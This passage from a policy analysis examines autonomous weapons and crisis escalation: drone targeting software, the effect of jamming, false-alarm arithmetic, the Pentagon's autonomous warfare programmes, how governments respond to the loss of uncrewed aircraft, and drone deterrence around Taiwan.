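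The software for Anduril's **Altius 600 and 700** drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate a swarm in which some drones search and others attack. The evidence for these abilities, and for Anduril's claim that operators approve each attack, comes mainly from the company itself. Just Security warns that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

LRASM, a stealthy missile, is the closest modern equivalent of the anti-ship Tomahawk. Lockheed Martin designed it to use its own sensors to pick out a particular ship from a group, while relying less on radio links and satellite navigation. Better recognition gives people more control over what the missile hits if the crew has chosen the ship before launch. But if the crew has only specified a type of warship, the same software selects which ship to attack.

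**Collaborative Combat Aircraft** are uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to accompany crewed fighters. Software can do much of the flying, but Air Force officials have said that a person will authorise the use of weapons. If they keep to that, the aircraft will be semi-autonomous under the directive, even though they are highly autonomous in flight. Scharre and Horowitz have little concern about software that avoids obstacles or dodges missiles, because it does not widen the range of targets a weapon may attack.

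**Armed drone boats** are harder to classify. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, as one that could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. A small boat can wait in a strait for much longer than a missile can fly, so its commander's original order may be days old by the time a ship appears.

In each of these systems, an order or a software setting may be all that stops the weapon from choosing targets. With approval, commanders could lift that restraint much faster than they could build a new fleet, so a rival government planning for war would be unwise to assume the restraint will stay in place.

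### Why jamming pushes the choice on board

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands. A jammer drowns them out by broadcasting noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 1 kilometre from an equally powerful jammer, the jamming it receives is 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Defenders usually place jammers near likely targets, so the link tends to fail near the end of the flight, when the pilot needs to choose what to hit.

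Engineers can respond to jamming by moving the last human decision earlier. With the Switchblade, the pilot picks a target and the software follows it through the jamming, which moves that decision earlier by a few seconds or minutes.

Ukraine relied more on software in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators selected groups of targets on their screens. A drone that lost its signal could adjust its route, use its camera to identify and prioritise targets, and explode on impact. The software may therefore have determined which aircraft in the operator's chosen group the drone hit. This is fairly safe at an airfield, because the target area is small and bombers look very different from anything else there.

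Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, and that the drone's sensors and AI let it find, select and attack a target without an operator. Ukraine examines captured Russian drones, so it probably knows what equipment they carry. But it is also at war with Russia, which may bias its account, and it can't tell from the equipment alone how often Russian troops let the drone choose its target.

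A 2021 UN report described Libyan government forces using the Turkish Kargu-2 drone against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator, which led some analysts to call the drone fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person is supposed to carry out its precision strikes. A witness could not have told from the explosion whether a person had controlled the strike.

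Jamming is a strong argument for letting software finish an attack, but less so for letting it start one. In Ukraine, both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps a pilot in control and is immune to radio jamming. But the cable can snag or break, and it limits the drone's range too much to reach a ship hundreds of kilometres away. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* concludes that fully autonomous weapons are necessary for a war in which American forces might have no communications at all.

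Drones that continue an attack after losing their link could strengthen deterrence. If every drone turns back, an enemy can defeat the fleet with jammers and has less reason to fear it. An enemy that knows the drones will carry on must find another defence, such as decoys that fool their cameras. But the jamming that cut off the pilots would also hinder a government trying to call off the attack, perhaps because the two sides have agreed a ceasefire.

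### RAND's tabletop experiment

RAND researchers compared remote control with autonomy in a wargame (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020, *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*). They adapted a commercial tabletop game in which a company of American troops, usually one or two hundred soldiers, fought Russian forces. They added rules for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, for vehicles whose crews had AI to help them understand their surroundings, and for enemy countermeasures such as jamming.

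Participants played a baseline game and then a game with the AI systems. Compared with the fully autonomous and crewed vehicles, the remotely operated ones had distinct weaknesses that an opponent could easily exploit. Players on both sides discussed these limits during play and changed how they used the machines. They sent robotic vehicles ahead as armed scouts and often used them as bait.

The result modestly supports the argument about jamming. The researchers ran only two games, and their own rules determined how much jamming impaired a vehicle. The experiment was mainly meant to get soldiers and engineers to work out what such vehicles would need, and Tarraf and colleagues say future games could represent the technology more realistically. Its main findings also concern how well the vehicles fought, not how often they attacked the wrong target.

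Using robots as bait may be the more important result for escalation. A commander who would never send a crew forward just to draw fire may readily send a machine. In a crisis, that could lead to a first shot neither government had planned.

### Why a low error rate can still mean many wrong attacks

Suppose a fleet of drones searches a region that contains 50 enemy missile launchers and 10,000 other vehicles. The software recognises 95 percent of the launchers and mistakes one in 1,000 of the other vehicles for a launcher. If the drones examine every vehicle and attack whatever the software identifies as a launcher, they attack an average of 47.5 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so about 17 percent of their attacks are on the wrong target.

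In general, if there are T targets and N other objects, a detection rate of d and a false-alarm rate of f, the share of detections that are wrong is fN / (fN + dT). The same arithmetic explained Patriot's false alarms in 2003. The table varies one or two of the invented numbers at a time and adds a ship's gun for comparison.

| Situation | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
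| 50 launchers, 10,000 other vehicles, 0.1% false alarms | 47.5 | 10 | 17% |
| The same, with 1% false alarms | 47.5 | 100 | 68% |
| 10 launchers left, 10,000 other vehicles, 0.1% false alarms | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Smaller area: 40 launchers, 500 other vehicles, 0.1% false alarms | 38 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Ship's gun: 5 missiles, 2 friendly aircraft, 1% false alarms | 4.75 | 0.02 | 0.4% |

The gun has the same false-alarm rate as the worst drone in the table, but it almost never fires at a harmless object because there are so few near the ship. A missile is also easier to identify, by its speed and course, than a parked launcher under a camouflage net, which may look a lot like a lorry.

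The third row shows that the share of mistaken attacks rises as the drones destroy more launchers. Once most of the launchers are gone, the lorries remain, and about half of any further attacks are on the wrong target, even though the software has not changed. A commander who approved the fleet on the first day of a war would need to reconsider that approval by the second week.

In the fourth row, the commander confines the search to a smaller area where launchers are common, which cuts the wrong share from 17 percent to about 1 percent with the same software. The directive's limit on geographic area is therefore one of the most useful controls available, provided both the drones and the launchers stay inside that area.

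Better software would also help, but to keep wrong attacks below 5 percent in the original region, it could mistake no more than about one in 4,000 harmless vehicles for a target. To be 95 percent confident that it met that limit, testers would need about 12,000 trials without a mistake.

An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors cluster. One false alarm in 1,000 might mean that the software occasionally misjudges any vehicle in poor light, or that it mistakes all ten milk tankers of one model in the region for launchers. In that case, a second drone running the same software would confirm the first one's mistake. A person watching the video would probably notice the milk tanker, which is a good reason to keep the video link when jamming allows it.

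Ten mistaken attacks spread across a region risk more escalation than one near a ship. Some might hit a neighbouring country's vehicles, or forces that matter to the enemy for reasons the drones' commander does not know. A nuclear missile launcher might also look like the conventional launchers the fleet was ordered to attack. The software would then classify the attack as correct, but the enemy might see it as an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces.

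### Project Agincourt and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now organising to buy such machines in much greater numbers. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he also started Project Agincourt to prepare for it over the following year. Hegseth argues in his memo that cheap, precise weapons made in very large numbers now threaten the expensive aircraft, ships and vehicles the US military relies on, according to Army Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

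Ukraine is his main example. The Straits Times reports that drones account for an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties there. This is good evidence that cheap drones work, but not that drones should choose their own targets, since a person can pilot a cheap drone.

Large numbers of drones create pressure for autonomy even without jamming. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. The operator then has at most 30 seconds to judge each target. With 100 drones, the operator has six seconds, about as long as a Phalanx crew gets when a missile comes within range. The Pentagon could hire more operators, but that would reduce the savings that make drone fleets attractive.

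Owen West and Max Strasiser lead the project. West, a former Marine and energy trader, took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Strasiser is a Navy SEAL senior chief. According to Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), West handles risk, money and scale, while Strasiser deals with how the machines would work in combat. They build on an office that Hegseth created about three months earlier to oversee all the department's uncrewed systems. That office had already absorbed several separate drone organisations (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

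A November 30 memo from West and Strasiser set the next deadlines. They had until December 4 to send the armed forces implementation guidance and direct them on careers in robotics, and they have until December 31 to consult Congress about the command's buying powers. The choice of commander is due to reach Trump a week later.

It is unclear how much the plan depends on Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), says the president can create one under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days. It also says that the commander would need Senate confirmation, and that the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The November memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already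 holds.

A Senate committee has proposed a similar Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with narrower buying powers. The politics may change before Congress decides, because Democrats won both chambers in November and take over the defence committees on January 3, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The Army has begun to follow Hegseth's lead. On October 1, its acting secretary ordered a new Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. He also told officials to prioritize several kinds of autonomous equipment for delivery no later than fiscal 2028. Army Times lists artillery and rockets, combat vehicles, systems for reconnaissance and finding targets, supply boats, and machines that clear minefields. A rocket launcher that drives itself to a firing position and waits for orders would count as autonomous, so the term need not mean that the equipment chooses what to attack.

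The published accounts of Project Agincourt do not answer that question for any of these weapons. The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, covers building uncrewed systems quickly and cheaply and keeping them adapted to the enemy, but does not mention who chooses targets. Press reports of Hegseth's speech, his September memo and the project's later letters also describe no new rule on human control. The command may still address the subject, since the directive applies to every weapon it buys. But its leaders have not given a date for deciding how much autonomy the weapons will have, though they have given dates for a commander, a budget discussion and a set of career paths.

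Their method of choosing weapons makes this omission more serious. In an October 19 letter, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk. Testing weapons in realistic conditions is better than relying on manufacturers' claims, and it might expose the kind of faults that the Gettysburg's crew discovered too late. But which weapons are chosen will depend largely on what West and Strasiser count as performance.

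Suppose two drones compete in the region with 50 launchers and 10,000 other vehicles. The first detects 95 percent of the launchers and has a 1 percent false-alarm rate, so it reports about 147 launchers destroyed, 100 of which were other vehicles. The second detects 80 percent and has a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, so it reports 41 destroyed, one of them wrongly. If officials rely on the drones' own reports, the first looks more than three times as good. To discover the mistake, someone would have to check what each drone had hit, which is easy on a test range but very hard behind enemy lines.

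## When uncrewed aircraft and vessels are attacked: evidence from real incidents

A large American drone fleet would lose some machines to a rival's fire before any war began. Governments have usually responded more mildly to such losses than to attacks on crewed craft. But the machines lost so far did not choose their own targets. Removing the crew from a weapon is a separate change from removing people from the decision to attack, and either can be made without the other.

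| | A person chooses the target | The weapon chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| People aboard | A fighter whose pilot fires at a chosen aircraft | A destroyer with its Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Nobody aboard | An MQ-9 drone flown by a distant pilot | A Harpy searching for radars |

Attacks on remotely piloted drones show how governments behave when nobody is aboard but people still make the decisions.

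### The Global Hawk and the EC-121

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) argues that this did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump's remarks support that view. The drone cost $130 million, but he stressed that nobody had been in it and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference" (Lin-Greenberg, *Wargame of Drones*, 2022).

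US forces nevertheless prepared to strike Iran. Trump called off the attack shortly before it was due. He wrote the next day that it would have killed about 150 people, which he said was not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone. The United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

Washington therefore came close to using force even though the aircraft had no crew. In his explanation, Trump weighed the loss of a machine against Iranian lives, so he might have approved a strike that he expected to kill nobody.

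Fifty years earlier, in 1969, North Korea shot down an EC-121, a crewed US Navy reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 Americans. The United States mobilised forces on a large scale, and Lin-Greenberg considers the threat of military action real in his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019). The deaths produced a bigger mobilisation than the loss of the Global Hawk did, but neither crisis ended in an American attack. The United States was also fighting in Vietnam at the time, which gave President Nixon a reason for caution that had nothing to do with the crew.

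### Two collisions and a seizure

The EP-3 and MQ-9 incidents are more alike because each began when a fighter pilot flew too close to an American surveillance aircraft. In 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed EP-3. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* recounts that the Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died and that the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, where China detained the crew. In 2023, a Russian fighter struck an MQ-9 over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. Washington protested, but it had no crew to recover or deaths to retaliate for.

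Using a drone takes the crew out of only one of the two aircraft, though. If the Russian pilot had died, as Wang did, Moscow would have had a death to respond to.

In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a "hazard to navigation". The United States said the seizure was unlawful because the drone was a "sovereign immune vessel", meaning government property that other states may not board or take. China agreed within days to return it. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* uses the dispute to show how inadvertent escalation could begin, since governments have not settled which rules protect uncrewed craft. China could also take the drone without fighting anyone, whereas seizing a crewed vessel would have meant boarding it and holding its sailors.

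These five incidents involved four opponents over more than 50 years, so they differed in much more than whether a crew was aboard. A closer comparison is Turkey's downing of a Russian drone in October 2015 and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia denied losing the drone and did not visibly retaliate. After losing the jet and a pilot, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions.

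Even this comparison is imperfect. The jet was the second Russian aircraft Turkey had shot down in two months, which may have added to Moscow's anger. Russia could also pretend the drone was not its own, but it could hardly disown a dead pilot. Being able to deny ownership may be part of why drone losses cause less trouble, but a government could not plausibly do so with a drone as recognisable as a Global Hawk.

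### Lin-Greenberg's experiments

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an Air Force reserve officer, tried to remove these other differences by running wargames that varied only the aircraft lost. In autumn 2017, he randomly assigned 28 people with military experience, from enlisted personnel to officers, to seven teams (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*). Each team played a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend to a senior commander how to respond.

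In the scenario, the fictional state of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over a US ally's territory, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, while all three that lost a crew did. Two of those three also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies. The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. Players on these teams joked about the loss but did not want to ignore it, because they thought doing nothing might encourage attacks on crewed aircraft.

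Seven games are too few to measure the size of the effect, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges, but such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, random assignment had only a 1 in 35 chance of putting exactly those three in the crewed games.

The games also stopped at the first response. The players faced a script rather than an opposing team, so the games do not show whether Katunia would have backed down or hit back. The players were also military planners, whereas in 2019 a civilian president made the decision.

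In the wargames, the teams with a crewed aircraft also had four deaths to respond to, so the games could not separate the effect of the aircraft being crewed from the effect of the deaths. Surveys in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation do separate them. He asked 78 military officers and 1,609 members of the American public how the United States should respond after a rival shot down a US aircraft in international airspace. Some read about an uncrewed Global Hawk, and others about a crewed U-2 whose pilot had died, been taken prisoner or been rescued. They chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. The table combines the public's answers about weak and strong rivals.

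| Aircraft lost | Officers who chose a show of force or a strike | Officers who chose a strike | Public who chose a show of force or a strike | Public who chose a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Global Hawk | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Deaths explain only part of the difference in responses to attacks on crewed aircraft and drones. An attack on a crewed aircraft shows that the attacker is willing to kill, even if the pilot survives. Public support for a military response was 16 percentage points higher for a U-2 whose pilot was safe than for a drone, with about 400 people in each group. The gap among officers was similar, but with only 19 in each of those two groups, it amounts to three people. A survey of 158 officers in Lin-Greenberg's 2022 article also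 found support for stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot survived than to the loss of a drone.

Restraint looks less certain in the surveys than in the wargames. Four of the 19 officers who read about the Global Hawk would have bombed the missile site, and the United States nearly did something similar in 2019.

### More incidents, but milder ones

A government may send an uncrewed aircraft or vessel somewhere it would not risk a crew. *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (Dizikes, 2025) reports that Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard, meaning that protection from a risk encourages people to take more of it. The other side may also be more willing to shoot, because it expects little retaliation.

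In a second scenario, Lin-Greenberg tested willingness to shoot down an armed aircraft that flew towards a coalition base and did not answer radio calls. When it was a drone, 51 percent of officers would have shot it down, compared with 10 percent when it was a crewed jet. Among the public, the figures were 36 percent and 9 percent.

The two aircraft posed the same threat, but officers were more likely to see the drone as hostile. One officer suggested that the jet might be having radio problems, and players in a related wargame wondered whether its pilot was lost or defecting. A drone can also lose its radio link, so officers had at least as much reason to suspect a fault in the drone. If people are slow to consider that possibility, they are more likely to fire on a malfunctioning drone than on a malfunctioning jet.

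Governments behave similarly. Pakistan shot down an Iranian drone that entered its airspace in 2017, although it had not fired on crewed Iranian aircraft that entered earlier. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down the Russian drones that entered their territory, according to Dizikes. When three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

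Whether drones make crises safer overall depends on how these effects add up. Alnajar, reviewing Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book *The Remote Revolution*, objects that it never combines "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a conclusion about total violence.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* offers rough evidence from a 2016 survey that asked 259 Americans about a territorial dispute. About 52 percent said they would send drones into the disputed area, and about 42 percent would send crewed aircraft. If the rival sent aircraft, 72 percent would shoot down a drone and 45 percent would shoot down a crewed aircraft. After losing a drone of their own, 23 percent would shoot down the rival's next military plane, compared with 64 percent after losing a crewed aircraft.

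Suppose, purely for illustration, that these shares were the chances of a government taking each step.

| In 100 disputes | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Government sends the aircraft | 52 | 42 |
| Rival shoots one down | 37 | 19 |
| Government retaliates | 9 | 12 |

For the same number of confrontations, drones lead to twice as many shootdowns as crewed aircraft but about 30 percent fewer acts of retaliation. That advantage could disappear, because a government that can fly drones cheaply will probably fly them more often. If it created about 40 percent more confrontations by using drones, retaliation would be as common as with crewed aircraft, and there would be nearly three times as many shootdowns.

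Governments do not base these decisions on opinion polls, and people in other countries may feel differently. CNAS put the same questions to 263 people in India, who were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for a lost drone. Their willingness to shoot down an intruder or to retaliate did not differ significantly between drones and crewed aircraft. CNAS suggests that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir may have made Indians more used to such clashes.

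Lin-Greenberg also expects restraint to weaken if attacks on drones continue, especially when a country has few drones and the losses begin to hamper its operations. A country with a large fleet could lose more machines before it felt forced to respond, but it could also send out far more of them for a rival to shoot at.

Milder retaliation can weaken deterrence. A Soviet attack on West Berlin would have killed American soldiers, but an attacker that sinks a drone boat can hope that Washington will not retaliate. RAND researchers likewise concluded from a wargame that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A drone boat can still deter by denial if it is good at sinking ships, but with no crew at risk, it does less to commit Washington to retaliate.

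### When the machine can shoot back

In all five American incidents, the lost craft had not attacked anyone, and people controlled it or had given it its task. The US government showed restraint after losing equipment. If an autonomous American drone sank a patrol boat and killed people aboard, the other side's government would have no reason to be lenient just because no American had been at risk.

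Trump's decision in 2019 also depended on having time to make it. If armed drones had been escorting the Global Hawk, with software allowed to attack any missile battery that fired on the group, they might have killed Iranian soldiers within minutes, before the president had heard about the loss. Any restraint he felt because only a machine was lost would have come too late to prevent those deaths. According to Dizikes, Lin-Greenberg considers the effect of greater autonomy an open question.

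CNA studied how uncrewed systems affect escalation at sea, mainly in peacetime competition, and found risks of deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation. Leaders may choose more aggressive actions when their own people are safe. Crews may cross the other side's threshold for escalation without meaning to, because nobody knows what that threshold is for uncrewed systems. A faulty vessel may enter sensitive waters or come too close to a foreign ship.

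CNA also noted that an operator on another continent may not know the local commander's instructions well, and that superiors may watch that operator less closely because no sailors are in danger. With autonomous craft, commanders would need a new way to turn their intentions into instructions that software can follow. The Gettysburg's crew had trouble staying aligned with the rest of its carrier group even though every ship had people aboard.

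On the other hand, CNA found that a commander may be more patient when an attack threatens only a machine. And without casualties, there is no need for a rescue mission that could itself start a fight. CNA gives no simple answer on whether uncrewed vessels make escalation more likely. It urges the United States to decide and publish how its forces will use and protect these vessels, and how they will treat foreign ones.

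### Rules for meeting an uncrewed vessel

Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, used a tabletop wargame to explore what such rules might contain. CNAS and Stanford's Hoover Institution ran the game for him, and Breaking Defense described it in 2024. In the scenario, set six years in the future, a US carrier group in the South China Sea was supporting the Philippines against Chinese incursions. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines, some controlled remotely by people and others by AI.

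Existing rules fit such an encounter badly. Some require a ship to keep sailors on lookout at all times, which an uncrewed vessel cannot do. Others, including agreements between the United States and China, explicitly cover only craft with crews. CNAS (2024) lists Shugart's proposed additions to these rules. The two countries would agree on standard signals for uncrewed craft, consider zones that armed ones must not enter, keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, and create a way to show that an operator has lost control of one.

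The last measure, a warning signal, could help a vessel that strays into something like Sacks's robotic blockade by giving the other side a reason to hold fire. But an attacker could send the same signal to bring an armed boat closer, so a captain might not trust it when tensions are high.

The experts in the game concluded that the United States should follow such rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by doing so, since it would probably program its vessels to behave that way anyway. Following the rules would also put pressure on Beijing and remove one source of dangerous surprises.

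He is probably right about collisions, because two vessels are less likely to hit each other if at least one behaves predictably. But predictability could do more harm in a dispute over territory. If Chinese captains knew that American drone boats always gave way, they could force the boats out of contested waters without firing a shot.

The exercises also suggested that such measures may not work in a full-blown crisis, although CNAS notes that uncrewed systems could help stability then because their loss may be easier to tolerate than a crew's. But War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* warns that both navies would have reasons to strike first, and that AI could speed up decisions so much that an accidental crisis might escalate faster than any before it. A government can stay calm about losing an uncrewed system only if it has time to confirm that it lost nothing else.

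## Autonomous drones in the defence of Taiwan: arguments about deterrence

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy about 170 kilometres from its coast, and has not ruled out taking it by force. In June 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said he wanted to use drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) quotes him as hoping the drones would make the invaders miserable for a month and give the rest of his forces time.

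Supporters think a force of autonomous drones would make an invasion of Taiwan look hopeless. Critics fear that it would make a crisis faster and harder to stop. The effect depends largely on how far the drones can travel and who can switch them off.

### What the Pentagon has bought

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other systems within two years. The systems had to be "attritable", the Pentagon's word for cheap enough to lose. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), spreading firepower over many cheap machines would make that firepower harder for an enemy to destroy, and the enemy might have to use a costly interceptor on each machine. The Pentagon chose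 systems including the Switchblade 600 and Altius-600 drones.

In *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. They cite a former official who said the armed forces had received "hundreds" of systems by June 2025, with thousands more on contract. Hicks and Sherman do not know whether the programme later reached its goal, and the exact number is classified.

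Some of the trouble was technical. Responsible Statecraft, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says some systems were unreliable, some were too expensive to buy in quantity, and some were little more than a concept when the Pentagon chose them. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. Without it, the drones can't fight as a coordinated force, which makes them a weaker deterrent.

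In late 2025, the Pentagon moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The Pentagon told The Washington Times (2025) that the entire programme had moved, although Hegseth had already given the part that defends against enemy drones to a different task force. The group's budget was $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon now plans to spend $54 billion, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026).

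The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) heard in March that the group leads on larger attack drones, while a programme called Drone Dominance buys small ones. Brest (2026) reports in *The US Military’s $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* that Drone Dominance has ordered 90,000 drones for about $450 million, or $5,000 each, and expects to buy about 300,000 in all. The official in charge told Brest he hoped to have so many that the United States would never need to use them.

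That total has little bearing on the Taiwan Strait, because a $5,000 drone cannot fly there from an American base. The United States would need much longer-range drones, which cost more, so it could afford fewer of them.

Ryan (2026) writes in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command* that the new command is supposed to take over the Pentagon's drone efforts and support the regional commands. So the admiral in Paparo's post would presumably still direct the drones in a war over Taiwan.

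Some officers in the region already want more than remote control. Major General Bernard Harrington leads a new Army command for the Pacific that aims to overwhelm enemy defences with long-range attack drones and use up their interceptors with decoys. 45eNord.ca's *La nouvelle unité de l'armée vise à « submerger » l'adversaire avec des drones* (2026) reports that he described software that matches targets to weapons, with a soldier on the loop rather than in it. This is still an aim, and a weapon that worked this way would need approval under Directive 3000.09.

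### How cheap drones might defeat an invasion

*Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026), a CNAS report, gives the most detailed version of the hellscape, adapting Paparo's idea for Taiwan's own forces. By one estimate, China's navy can land only 19,000 troops in one trip, so its ships would have to cross the strait many times. Sinking or damaging a landing ship on its first crossing would therefore also prevent its later crossings.

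Their defence begins about 80 kilometres from Taiwan, where the fleet would meet long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones and missiles. From 40 kilometres to 5 kilometres out, sea mines would slow the landing craft while drones attacked them. Short-range drones would cover the last stretch of water and the beaches.

The outer part of this defence needs the most autonomy, because jamming could cut the defenders' radio links. Launch crews would need to know only the fleet's rough position and heading. Each weapon would then search with its own sensors and attack any ship it found. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that some weapons would hit unimportant ships, since Taiwan could not rely on radio links to direct them to better targets.

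They estimate that a raid by 100 attack drones and 50 Harpoon missiles could damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit only two or three. Taiwan recently bought 400 Harpoons, enough for eight such raids. Those raids would damage about 80 ships if every missile survived China's opening bombardment and every raid did as well as the first. Later raids might do better as the fleet ran out of interceptors. Even in this optimistic plan, the expensive missiles do most of the damage while the cheap drones help largely by drawing fire.

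Taiwan is far from having such a force. It wants more than 200,000 aerial drones and 1,300 drone boats, and a $7 billion budget approved in August will be spent over six years, according to Hindustan Times' *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China*. Some of its new drone units are still waiting for money to buy any drones.

An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that Taiwan is unlikely to build the force. Its armed forces prefer fighter jets and warships, partly because these make Taiwan look like a sovereign state, and its main parties disagree about how serious the Chinese threat is. The essay concludes that a firm American commitment would still deter China better than a plan for Taiwan to fight alone.

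An effective force might not deter China either. In November 2025, former officials and other experts played Aquatic Tiger, a two-day wargame about long-range underwater drones. The drones sank Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, south of Taiwan, but in the shallow Taiwan Strait China destroyed drones faster than the US team could replace them. The leader of the China team concluded that such drones could change how China fought but not whether it fought, because its leaders would make that decision for political reasons.

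This was one game about one kind of drone, so it does not show that a full hellscape would fail. But its political point applies more widely. Deterrence by denial works on leaders who are mainly concerned with whether a landing would succeed, but less well on those who think they are about to lose Taiwan for good and would accept poor odds.

### A threat that does not wait for a decision

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat becomes more believable when the person making it cannot easily back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it, for example, shows the enemy that it will not retreat. A president who promises to defend Taiwan can still change his mind, and might well do so when faced with a war against a nuclear power. The United States has long been deliberately vague about whether it would fight. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that President Biden repeatedly said it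 would, while President Trump has been less clear. China could hope that a few days of argument in Washington would give its troops time to land.

Drones with standing orders to attack an invasion fleet would do so once it came within range, even if the president was undecided or cut off from his forces. The invader could no longer hope that either would hold off an attack. This is the best argument for autonomy itself as a deterrent, as opposed to cheap drones that people steer.

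But somebody has to switch the drones on. If the president does it during a crisis, he may hesitate just as he would have over an order to attack. If the drones are always on, they can make mistakes in peacetime. Suppose 200 harmless ships pass through their area each day, and the drones attack only one in 100,000. Over ten years, they would attack about seven. In a two-week war, the same error rate would mean about a 3 percent chance of attacking a harmless ship.

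A permanently armed tripwire like the one in Sacks's blockade is therefore a poor fit for a busy strait, so the drones would have to stay switched off until an invasion looked likely. This would still help deterrence, because a leader may find it easier to arm drones as a warning than to order an attack that will kill thousands of people.

The commitment also does not require taking humans out of the loop. With a human on the loop, the attack would go ahead unless the president stopped it, so indecision would not prevent it. Washington would get most of the benefit of an automatic response and could still call off the attack, at least while the radio links lasted.

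To be deterred, China would also have to know about the drones and believe they worked. Hicks and her colleagues wanted Replicator's publicity to deter China, but they kept most of the programme's systems secret and agreed with Congress not to reveal which budget lines paid for it. Hicks and Sherman quote Chinese commentators who called the programme "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy", but Chinese state television gave it a half-hour special on its first anniversary.

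A Chinese defence ministry spokesman responded more angrily to Paparo's plan, warning that people who wanted to turn others' homeland into hell should prepare to burn there themselves, according to *US, Taiwan, China race to improve military drone technology* (2024). He added that threats never work on China. Such statements are poor evidence of what Chinese planners believe, because a government deterred by a threat would be unlikely to admit it.

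Sacks recommends testing autonomous weapons openly so that rivals can see how reliable they are. A public test could show China that a drone can find and hit a ship under jamming. But it would also help China design decoys and jammers, and it could not show whether the drones would be in autonomous mode on the day of an invasion.

Schelling also argued that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person expects to be safe after stopping, a point that advocates of automatic response tend to neglect. If Chinese leaders thought the drones might attack ships that stayed in port or turned back, they would gain little by holding the fleet back. A drone force must therefore be reliable both in attacking an invasion and in leaving everyone else alone. Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan focuses almost entirely on attacking the fleet. That is understandable once an invasion has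 begun, but it makes their weapons badly suited to the weeks of crisis beforehand.

A military can also try to deter an enemy by being unpredictable. Sacks cites a 2013 report by China's Academy of Military Science, which argued that uncertainty about new weapons and methods strengthens deterrence. Schelling also thought that a risk neither side fully controlled could make both more careful. But this works only while both sides can still step back, and software that misreads a withdrawal could remove that option.

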